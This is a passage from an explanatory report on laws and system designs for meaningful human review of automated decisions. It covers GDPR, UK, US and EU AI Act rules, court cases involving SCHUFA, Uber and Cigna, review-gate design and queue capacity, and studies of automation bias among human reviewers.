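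The burden of proof makes these rules harder to evade. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice. A careful employer would therefore have a person corroborate every dismissal that involved a score.

The penalties are a weaker incentive. A critical article in the National Law Review points out that employees can't sue for lost wages or emotional distress under the Act. State officials and public prosecutors enforce it through a civil penalty of $500 per violation, and employees may be able to pursue penalties on the state's behalf. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, but if they rarely do, the penalty may cost a large employer less than a proper investigation. Unions can waive the Act's requirements in a collective agreement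 that meets certain conditions.

### The GDPR and its exceptions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is much broader. It restricts decisions by companies and public bodies that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. In 1978, decades before the GDPR, a French law barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour solely by automated processing.

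Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 require human involvement to be meaningful rather than token, so a decision is still covered if an employee approves every score. The guidelines also treat the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects, which makes human involvement before the decision the default.

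An organisation may automate the decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

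Under these exceptions, a person reviews a decision only on request, rather than before it takes effect. An EU country could pass a law, with safeguards, that allowed a benefits agency like the hypothetical one to refuse all 1,000 flagged claims automatically. Claimants would then have to request human review, and the agency's appeal figures suggest that few would get a correction that way.

### When producing the score is the decision

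An organisation might also try to avoid Article 22 by having one company produce the score and another act on it. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, supplied information about a woman to a bank that then refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, it gave only an outline. It argued that its customers made the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument on 7 December 2023. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had indicated that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If the law applied only to the bank, the applicant would face a bank that couldn't explain the score and a credit bureau that understood it but claimed to have decided nothing.

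The ruling matters for thresholds because the company that calculates a score often doesn't control the cut-off. A bank chooses its own, and the credit bureau may not know what it is. But if the bank refuses nearly everyone below the cut-off, the score has already determined the outcome, even if an employee signs the refusal letters.

The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. The override rate, the share of machine recommendations that reviewers reject, would be useful evidence, although a low rate may also mean the recommendations are good. Suppose the invented agency bought its scores from a contractor. If caseworkers refused 990 of the 1,000 flagged claims, the contractor would have trouble denying that the agency drew strongly on the scores. If they refused 600 after checking the evidence, the contractor would have a much better case.

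A company whose score counts as the decision must qualify for one of the exceptions and give people an explanation. In February 2025 the same court ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. Rijo notes that organisations claiming trade secrecy must submit that claim to the competent authority or court rather than use it to refuse an answer.

### Uber and symbolic review

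Uber's dispute with its drivers shows how a court can test a claim that people took part in a decision. Uber notified several drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, says the drivers had no personal contact with the company and lost a significant amount of income. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, adds that Uber called the deactivations final, with no way to get the accounts back.

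Uber argued that its deactivation decisions had a "human in the loop". According to a summary by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found on 4 April 2023 that the human reviews were only a symbolic act. The deactivations therefore counted as solely automated.

The court based that finding on how the reviews were carried out, so having a reviewer somewhere in the procedure was not enough. A reviewer who has no contact with the driver, as happened here, has to judge a suspicion of fraud largely from the records that raised it, and can't learn, for example, that a closed road explains a long detour. Hearing the person isn't always necessary for a meaningful review, but an organisation that skips it should be able to show what else the reviewer examined.

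The court also refused to let Uber use trade secrecy to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had not complied with the order in the case of two drivers. ADCU, the drivers' union, said the penalties came to €584,000.

In August 2026, after a separate investigation, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The authority found that Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low.

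CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection authority, describes the ground as the "complete absence of human intervention", so the case did not depend on the quality of a review. According to the Greek news site Newsbeast, Uber disputes this, saying that its policies include human reviews and that it never automated permanent deactivations, and it considers the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

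The Dutch authority treated temporary deactivations as automated decisions with significant effects, because drivers could not earn money through Uber while they lasted. If the decision stands, an organisation that freezes an account at once and has a person review it the next day can't assume that the later review makes the freeze a human decision. It may need one of Article 22's exceptions for the freeze itself.

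### The UK's move to permission with safeguards

The UK kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced the rule with Articles 22A to 22D. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new articles do not apply to earlier decisions.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. An organisation may usually make significant decisions this way if, as Article 22C requires, it gives people information about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

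The restrictions remain tighter for sensitive data. An organisation may use health data in a solely automated significant decision only if it meets one of two conditions. Either the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data involved, or the decision serves a substantial public interest and is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. With the safeguards in place, a British version of the invented agency could automatically refuse a claim based on earnings alone, but it would need to meet one of those conditions to do the same with a disability claim.

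The Act sets different tests for police work and for the intelligence services. The police can skip the usual safeguards when, for example, applying them would prejudice an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, even if nobody asks. For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives a human no opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would apparently not count as entirely automated if an officer could have stepped in but never did, although this would not satisfy Article 22A.

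The government argued that the old rule was hard to interpret and confined organisations to a few narrow grounds, which discouraged useful automation, and that the safeguards would still protect people. Critics, including the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, replied that the change shifts the burden onto the people affected, who must discover and challenge a mistake after it has done harm. They also objected to the powers the Act gives ministers. Under Article 22D, a minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that define what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement in particular cases.

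The critics are right about decisions like the invented agency's refusals, where appeals correct far fewer errors than human review before the decision takes effect would. The government's argument is stronger for decisions such as a bank's offer of a higher credit limit, where a mistake usually does little harm and the customer can ask again. But the new articles base stricter treatment mainly on whether a decision uses sensitive data, rather than on how serious the harm could be, even though refusing someone their only income can do far more harm than a minor decision involving health data.

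### What counts as meaningful in the UK

How much the reform changes depends heavily on how regulators and courts interpret "meaningful". According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 requires reviewers to have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Occasional spot checks are not enough, and the human involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Sampling decisions afterwards may improve a system, but it doesn't count as human involvement in those decisions.

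The draft also covers actions that affect some people more than others. An automatic freeze on a bank account, for example, may barely affect one customer but leave another unable to pay rent. The ICO encourages organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they are confident they can distinguish between such cases, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

In October 2026 the ICO applied similar ideas to AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO expects organisations to assess the whole workflow, since human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions may not be meaningful. It recommends that the reviewer have the authority to change the outcome and weigh the factors the system relied on. For example, if one program chooses which documents to request from a claimant,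 another summarises them and a third recommends refusal, a caseworker who reads only the summary can't tell what the programs left out.

These criteria don't suit DWP's check on benefit advances well. DWP's employees don't know that a model referred the request, so they can't weigh the model's logic or limitations. But they also have no recommendation to copy, and they decide from the evidence. That seems to protect against rubber-stamping better than a course on how the model works, and it would be odd if the final guidance treated the check as less meaningful.

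Organisations often misjudge whether their decisions count as solely automated. The ICO's impact assessment for the draft cites evidence that they apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO also spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many employers who use it were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to a summary published by the legal directory Chambers.

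The guidance still appears to be a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026 and the ICO planned to publish a final version that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0*, a report on online advertising dated 13 November 2026, still refers to its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

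### Opt-outs and appeals in California and Colorado

California's privacy rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. They cover businesses rather than public agencies, and they define human involvement more clearly than Article 22 or Article 22A does. The person must know how to interpret the system's output, must analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision.

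If a business's process fails that test for a significant decision, such as one on a loan or a job, the business must tell people about the system before using it and generally let them opt out. In many cases it can skip the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. A business can therefore either have a person genuinely make the decision before it takes effect or give people rights that they must exercise themselves. The opt-out applies before the decision, but it protects only people who read the notice and act on it.

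Colorado's SB 26-189, which also applies from January 2027, relies on human review after an adverse decision and has no general requirement for review before a decision takes effect. In California, complying with SB 947 does not exempt a business from the state's privacy rules, so employers will need to consider the two separately.

### Oversight without approval of each case

Except for its two-person rule for biometric matches, Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the system as a whole. It applies to high-risk systems, including many used by public authorities to assess eligibility for benefits and by employers to choose staff. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The organisation using the system must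 assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of this requires a person to approve each output. An official who monitored the invented agency's results and could switch the system off might satisfy Article 14 even if the system refused claims by itself. Whether the agency could lawfully issue those refusals would depend on Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies alongside the AI Act. Compliance with Article 14 therefore does not prove that a person made the decision.

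Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for remote biometric identification and in areas such as benefits, credit and employment. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The delay does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR, so until December 2027 someone in the EU who loses a benefit or a job to an automated decision has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

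## Building a review step that holds the decision until a person has made it

A review step works only if the agency's systems can't carry out a refusal until a caseworker has recorded the decision to refuse. An instruction in the staff manual won't guarantee that. Michigan's procedures gave staff a role in many fraud findings, yet a batch process closed at least one case that an employee later swore she had decided herself.

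### The states of a case

A reliable way to build a gate is to give every case a state and let each program act only on cases in the right state. The invented agency needs six states.

| State | Meaning | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Scored | The model has scored the claim | Below 90, the agency pays; at 90 or above, the claim becomes held |
| Held | The claim is waiting for a caseworker, and a deadline is running | A caseworker opens it, or the deadline passes |
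| Under review | A named caseworker is examining it and may ask for more evidence | The caseworker decides, or the deadline passes |
| Decided | The caseworker has recorded the outcome and the reasons | The agency sends its letter and pays or refuses |
| In force | The outcome has taken effect | The claimant can appeal |
| Expired | The deadline passed before anyone decided | A default applies |

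No part of a refusal should reach the claimant or another computer system before the claim is "decided". The programs that print refusal letters and stop payments should therefore work only from the list of decided claims. If the review software fails, refusals should wait while payments below 90 continue. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit for AI, suggests agreeing in advance on a fallback, such as manual handling, and on how long it can replace the system.

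The hold applies only to the refusal. The agency should keep paying an existing claimant during the review, and the caseworker can still phone a claimant or ask for a payslip.

"Expired" needs to be separate from "decided". Otherwise the agency's records will credit a caseworker with decisions that nobody made.

### Where a hold leaks

Even when a claim is correctly marked as held, the refusal can take effect by another route. For example, a nightly print run might include letters to everyone with a flagged claim, telling them that the agency has found a problem. Some people would then withdraw a valid claim or repay money they didn't owe. If the agency has to write to a claimant during the review, it should name the missing document and explain that it hasn't made a decision yet.

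A flag can also take effect before review through a partner agency. Suppose the agency sends its flags each night to a city housing office, which suspends rent support for everyone on the list. Two days later a caseworker clears one of the claims, but the housing office never finds out. The agency should share decisions instead of flags. If a partner needs the flags early, it should agree not to act on a flag alone, and the agency should send it every correction. EDPS mentions a more extreme case in policing, where a system picks out suspects for arrest and search, and officers release them only after a human assessment.

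The most harmful way around the review step is probably a "provisional" stop with no end date. DWP suspended some flagged claimants' benefits for months this way. Every stop should have a date on which payment resumes automatically unless a named person has recorded a decision or a single extension, with reasons. The agency also shouldn't pause this deadline whenever it is waiting for the claimant, because a vague request for "further evidence" could then extend the stop indefinitely.

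The agency can easily test for all three leaks by putting a dummy claim with a score of 95 into the live system, leaving it unreviewed and checking whether the system sends a letter or message or stops a payment.

### When the deadline passes

Some claims will reach the deadline without a decision, so the agency has to choose a default outcome for them. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 flagged claims expire in a month, with the usual proportion of fraud. The agency would pay 30 fraudulent claims if it paid all 50, or wrongly refuse 20 people if it refused them all. Payment is the safer default when a wrong refusal does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a wrong payment, which is likely for a benefit that people live on.

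The two defaults also give managers different incentives. If expired claims become refusals, an understaffed agency saves money by being slow, and it refuses people without anyone having decided to. Those refusals are automated, whatever the procedure is called, so a law that requires a human decision would forbid them. If expired claims become payments, delay costs the agency money, so its managers have a reason to hire enough caseworkers.

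Fraudsters could exploit payment by default by filing more claims at once than caseworkers can review before the deadline. Claims that expire without a decision may also be less likely than average to be valid, since difficult files take longest. The agency can limit the losses by passing undecided claims to a supervisor a few days before the deadline, and by paying only the first instalment of an expired claim while the review continues.

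If no one has decided on a firearms licence by the deadline, the default has to be refusal. A bank that has frozen a transfer has a harder choice, because releasing it may lose the money for good and keeping it frozen may leave a customer unable to pay rent. The bank could release small transfers at the deadline and have a senior analyst decide the large ones.

### One reviewer or two

EDPS describes two ways to have a second person check a decision. In the sequential version, the second reviewer sees the first one's decision and confirms or challenges it. In the parallel version, both judge the case without knowing the other's view. EDPS considers the sequential version well suited to administrative work where there is time to deliberate, and the parallel version to fast, safety-critical work such as air traffic control.

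For benefit refusals, though, parallel review seems better even when there is plenty of time, because a second caseworker who sees the first one's conclusion may simply agree with it. The agency can keep most of the convenience of sequential review by giving the second caseworker the same file and any new evidence, but hiding the first conclusion.

Requiring a second caseworker to agree to every refusal can greatly reduce wrong refusals. With the 70% catch rate assumed earlier, the first caseworker wrongly refuses 120 legitimate claimants and correctly refuses 540 fraudulent claims. If the second caseworker performs as well as the first on these 660 claims, wrong refusals fall from 120 to 36. But the second caseworker also wrongly clears 54 of the fraudulent claims that the first refused, and the agency has to pay for 660 extra reviews.

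In practice the second reviewer will do worse than that, because two people who look at the same misleading wage record tend to make the same mistake. If the second caseworker catches only 20% of the remaining errors, 96 people still wrongly lose their benefit, and the agency might prevent more errors by giving the first caseworker extra time. A second reviewer is easiest to justify for the most serious outcomes, such as a finding of fraud with a penalty.

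### What the reviewer sees, and when

People who see a machine's answer first tend to shift their own judgment towards it. EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. EDPS suggests having reviewers record their own judgment before the system shows its output, at least in work that isn't urgent.

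When the model detects something a caseworker might miss, such as 30 claims that share a bank account, the screen should show the shared account, which the caseworker can check. Catching such patterns is the main argument for showing the score, but a score of 95 adds little once the account is on the screen. The invented agency's score is also misleading, since only 60% of claims that score 90 or more are fraudulent. An agency that insists on showing the score should put that percentage beside it.

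Even with the score hidden, caseworkers know roughly how the model scored each claim if every claim in the queue scored at least 90. DWP deals with this by mixing a control group into its reviewers' work, so that reviewers can't assume a referred claim is suspicious. For the invented agency, adding 50 ordinary claims a month would take about 25 hours of staff time, at half an hour each.

The evidence on the screen matters more than the score. A caseworker should see:

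- the original documents, including weekly pay records where they exist, and not just a figure that the system calculated from them
- the rule that the claim may break
- what is missing or out of date
- the claimant's own account, with a telephone number.

Automatic explanations are a poor substitute for any of this. In another experiment that EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, some with recommendations from a model. Their choices got significantly worse when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Other research that EDPS cites found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is simple. A plausible way to reconcile these findings is that an explanation helps when it gives the reviewer something to check. For example, a caseworker who reads "the employer reported a quarterly total and no weekly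 figures" knows to call the employer, but one who reads only "irregular income pattern" has to take it on trust.

Small features of the form can also push reviewers towards agreeing with the machine. EDPS warns that even the colours on a display can encourage hasty acceptance. The ICO toolkit sensibly asks organisations to log each override and the reasons for it, but if caseworkers have to write a paragraph only when they disagree with the machine, agreeing is quicker. The toolkit also asks for a record of what reviewers considered in reaching their final decision. The agency should require written reasons for every refusal and make clearing a claim at least as easy as refusing one.

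These measures don't help a reviewer whose managers won't accept the reviewer's decision. The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues: reviewers need a way to override the system, the information to judge its output, the authority to reject it, and intentions that fit the role. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally change the category, but some lacked the authority in practice because their local managers discouraged or prohibited it. In Robodebt, the problem was intentions, since targets for the number of debt notices rewarded staff for approving them without proper review.

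### Bypassing the gate in an emergency

Suppose the agency discovers on a Friday evening that 300 new claims name the same bank account. Most scored below 90, so they will be paid at midnight, and nobody can review 300 files by then. A rule that allowed no exceptions would force the agency to pay them.

The agency can allow a narrow bypass. A duty manager, who should not be the person responsible for the savings target, may stop payment on the listed claims after writing down the reason. The manager may not refuse the claims. After two working days, the stop ends for every claim that a caseworker hasn't decided to refuse.

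Someone outside the fraud team should examine every bypass on the next working day and check whether the emergency was real, whether the list included unrelated claims, and whether everyone on it has since had a decision or a payment. The agency should also publish how often it uses the power. If managers use it every week, it has become normal procedure, and the agency should either staff the gate properly or acknowledge that it doesn't have a working gate.

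A bypass in the claimant's favour needs far less protection. If someone is about to be evicted, any caseworker should be able to release the payment before the review is complete, and the agency can check a sample of these payments later.

### Time per case and the length of the queue

The invented agency has five reviewers, who each spend six hours a day on cases, 20 days a month. Together they have 36,000 minutes a month, or 36 minutes for each of the 1,000 flagged claims. A second review of each of the 660 refusals would cut that to about 22 minutes per review.

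In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) expresses the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of cases, *L* the time each needs and *C* the reviewers' total time. When *V* × *L* exceeds *C*, reviewers either leave some cases unread or look at each one less thoroughly. Naito presents this as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, but cites supporting evidence from patent offices. When a promotion reduced the hours an examiner had for each application, the examiner searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

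If a proper review takes 30 minutes, the agency needs 30,000 of its 36,000 minutes. If one reviewer is off sick for a month, the other four can handle only 960 claims, so the backlog grows by 40.

Little's law links the size of a backlog to the delay. In a system that is stable over time,

average number of open cases = average arrivals per day × average days each case stays open.

The agency flags 50 claims per working day. If claims stay open for an average of three working days, about 150 are open at any time. A manager can also use the law to calculate the average time from the number of open claims. If 400 claims are open, and arrivals and backlog are steady, the average claim is taking eight working days, even if the official target is three. This calculation holds regardless of how the agency orders the queue or how much the reviews vary in length.

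Much of those three days may be spent waiting for an employer to reply. The wait for a reviewer, by contrast, stays short while the team has spare capacity and rises steeply as that capacity runs out. With 30-minute reviews, the five reviewers can finish 60 claims a day. A standard simplified model treats them as one very fast reviewer, with claims arriving at random and reviews varying in length. The average time to a decision, excluding any wait for documents, is then 1 ÷ (60 − *a*) days, where *a* is the number of claims arriving per day.

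| Claims per day | Capacity in use | Average time to a decision | Average open claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 0.1 days | 5 |
| 55 | 92% | 0.2 days | 11 |
| 58 | 97% | 0.5 days | 29 |
| 59 | 98% | 1 day | 59 |
| 59.5 | 99% | 2 days | 119 |
| 60 | 100% | No stable average | Keeps growing |

An 18% rise in claims, from 50 to 59 a day, makes the average delay ten times as long because reviewers can't save up spare time. An hour left unused on a quiet Monday can't be used for the extra claims that arrive on Tuesday, so those claims wait. A team with slack clears Tuesday's backlog by Wednesday, but a team that is 98% busy has hardly any spare time to catch up, so the next busy day adds to the existing queue. Real claims often come in surges, for example after a holiday, which makes the delays longer than those in the table.

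An agency should therefore plan to use perhaps 80% to 85% of its reviewers' time, although that will look wasteful in a budget. It should also decide in advance what to do when more claims arrive than reviewers can handle. The time spent on each case is the easiest thing to cut, because hiring takes months, a longer queue brings complaints, and nobody outside the office can see how long a review takes. The ICO toolkit calls for manageable caseloads and enough time per task. A firm daily maximum per reviewer would provide both, with excess claims going to temporary staff or to the default for expired claims. The agency can also change how many claims it flags by moving the threshold.

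Hiring more reviewers may not be enough on its own for long. Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers keeps it within capacity for only 2.6 more years. His argument concerns places such as patent offices, where anyone can submit work and AI makes submitting easy, but a benefits agency that receives many AI-written claims could face the same problem.

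### Cigna's batches

Human reviewers can end up spending almost no time on each case, as ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 about Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Cigna used a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to compare the treatment on a bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. When they didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor to sign the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials at a time in about ten seconds.

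At that average, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which works out to roughly 40 hours of review. The doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, himself a doctor, appealed, and Cigna upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his medical record and found that the test was justified. Few patients pursue a denial to independent review, and Cigna had estimated that only 5% would appeal.

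Cigna disputes much of this account. Cigna (2023) said that PxDx covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it checked claims only after treatment, and that most patients paid nothing extra after a denial. On its website, Cigna adds that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through the process and that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* reports Cigna's position that mismatched claims go to a physician for individual review, in batches of no more than 50. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another. It said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

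Part of that defence is reasonable. Paying matching claims automatically is a one-sided gate, and a long review adds little if the only fault is a wrong code. The finances are harder to defend. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna expected that adding a nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. On those figures, a proper review would have cost more than it saved, so the denials made financial sense only if doctors barely looked at them. If a real review would cost more than the refusal saves, the organisation should pay the claim, as Cigna had been doing with the nerve test.

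Batch sign-off is sometimes appropriate. If a faulty wage feed causes 200 false flags, one caseworker should be able to clear them all at once. But refusals need individual review, because the review step is meant to find people to whom the general rule doesn't apply. The software should make the reviewer open each file and record a separate decision before a refusal can take effect.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) found no genuine dispute that three of the six named plaintiffs had never been subject to PxDx. The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let the other three plaintiffs argue that Cigna had breached its duty to them. Courthouse News quotes him as saying it would be an "abuse of discretion" to treat the plan's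 terms as satisfied because a medical director "pushes the button". On a motion to dismiss, a court generally accepts the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Cigna's doctors worked this way. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), another plaintiff left in August 2026, so two remain. In the same filing, the two sides reported that they had mostly finished producing documents, and asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to argue that the case should cover everyone whose claims Cigna denied through PxDx. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

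## Measuring whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

The invented agency's gate does little good unless its caseworkers catch a large share of the wrong flags, and the 70% catch rate used so far is only an assumption. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks such assumptions are usually wrong. His 2022 paper, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee public-sector algorithms. He concluded that people can't do what the policies ask of them, and that requiring oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable.

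### Green's argument

Green reasonably worries that the algorithms governments use in courts, policing and welfare make errors, can be biased, and apply fixed rules to people whose circumstances the rules don't fit. Policymakers respond by permitting the algorithm as long as a person oversees it. But if that person can't tell good output from bad, the risks remain. The agency can also point critics to the oversight, so it faces less pressure to repair or abandon the system, and when something goes wrong it can blame the employee who approved the decision.

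In one wrongful arrest in Detroit, police relied solely on a facial recognition match that was clearly incorrect. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but their superiors had chosen to give them such an unreliable tool.

Twenty of the 41 documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, but an agency can get around that restriction by adding a person who approves everything. Fourteen rely on staff discretion to override the algorithm, but Green cites evidence that people often override correct recommendations and follow incorrect ones. The other seven call for "meaningful" oversight, usually by someone who understands the system, but Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in incorrect recommendations.

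Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when a caseworker refuses a claim although a payslip in the file supports it. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the machine raised no alert. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. People can also show the opposite bias, algorithm aversion, and ignore a tool they have seen make mistakes even when it is more accurate than they are.

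Green would keep human reviewers, but he proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and show by experiment that people can oversee it. The experiments would begin with members of the public, who are cheap to recruit, and move on to the staff who would do the job. The agency would then publish its case and need approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the city council's consent.

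Part of this argument holds however good the reviewers are. For example, careful casework could not have made Robodebt's use of averaged income lawful. But whether people can catch a machine's errors is a factual question, and the studies' findings are more mixed than Green's account.

### Studies of bail and child welfare

The evidence against reviewers is strongest for bail. After an arrest in the United States, a court decides whether to release the defendant until trial, and many courts use a score that estimates the risk of a new arrest or a missed court date. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, built such a score from government records and recruited 554 people online. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated each one's risk, and a randomly chosen group also saw the score. All the defendants had been released, so the researchers knew whether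 each had been arrested again or missed a court date.

| Who made the prediction | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Participants without the score | 17.7% |
| Participants with the score | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 10.1% |

The score improved participants' predictions, but they would have made fewer false positives by copying it. They matched it in only 40.8% of predictions, and departing from it tended to make them less accurate. They couldn't judge how accurate the score was for the defendants they assessed, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they did. They also added a bias of their own. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, its influence on participants' predictions was about 26% stronger for Black defendants than for white ones.

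The participants were members of the public whose only stake was a bonus of up to $2. More importantly, they had almost no way to find an error, because the profiles contained only the five facts the score used, plus race and gender, and they couldn't ask for more.

Real judges do little better on average. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. The decisions came from one US city and began in October 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers developed statistical methods to account for the missing outcomes. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that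 most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and to have reacted less strongly to striking events. So people can improve on a score, but an organisation can't assume its own reviewers will.

A malfunction in Allegheny County's child welfare tool allowed a rarer kind of test of the workers who used it. The model received wrong inputs, often zeros, so staff sometimes saw a different score from the one it should have produced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff did, using 11,802 referrals from before and after the county introduced the tool.

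Staff chose not to investigate 34% of the cases that the tool labelled as mandatory to investigate, and 43% of those it labelled by mistake, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. If the invented agency's caseworkers caught 43% of the wrong flags, they would clear 172 legitimate claimants and wrongly refuse 228. Clearing 172 is far better than the 32 refusals that appeals correct, but well short of the 280 that the agency was counting on.

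The staff were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The county then offered services in more than half of the investigated cases that had scored too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases, which suggests that the staff had spotted real problems.

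However, the 43% is an imprecise measure of how often reviewers caught errors, because many of the scoring errors were small and a label counts as wrong only because it differs from the recalculated one. A child whose score should have been 17 instead of 18 may still have needed a visit.

*Better Together?* (2025) avoids that difficulty with a field experiment in child protection. Workers could see risk scores for one group of children but not the other, and the researchers compared how much harm each group later suffered, so the result doesn't depend on treating the algorithm as correct. Among children with low scores, the tool reduced racial disparities in harm, so a score can sometimes make people's decisions fairer, contrary to what Green and Chen found.

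Broader experiments support Green's caution. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone, although the combination tended to help when people alone outperformed the AI. In a 2025 European Commission experiment on hiring and lending, professionals were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from a fair one.

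### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from information the reviewer had and the model lacked. The Allegheny staff had heard the call or read a record of it, and they could look up the correct family history in the county's data system when the model was using zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired later would do as well, and an agency that has used a model for ten years should worry about that too.

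Whether reviewers can catch errors also depends on the kind of question. A bail judge has to predict what someone will do, which nobody can look up. A benefits caseworker usually has to establish something that has already happened, such as whether a claimant worked in a particular week, and an employer's records may settle it. Without those records, the caseworker is in much the same position as the online volunteers.

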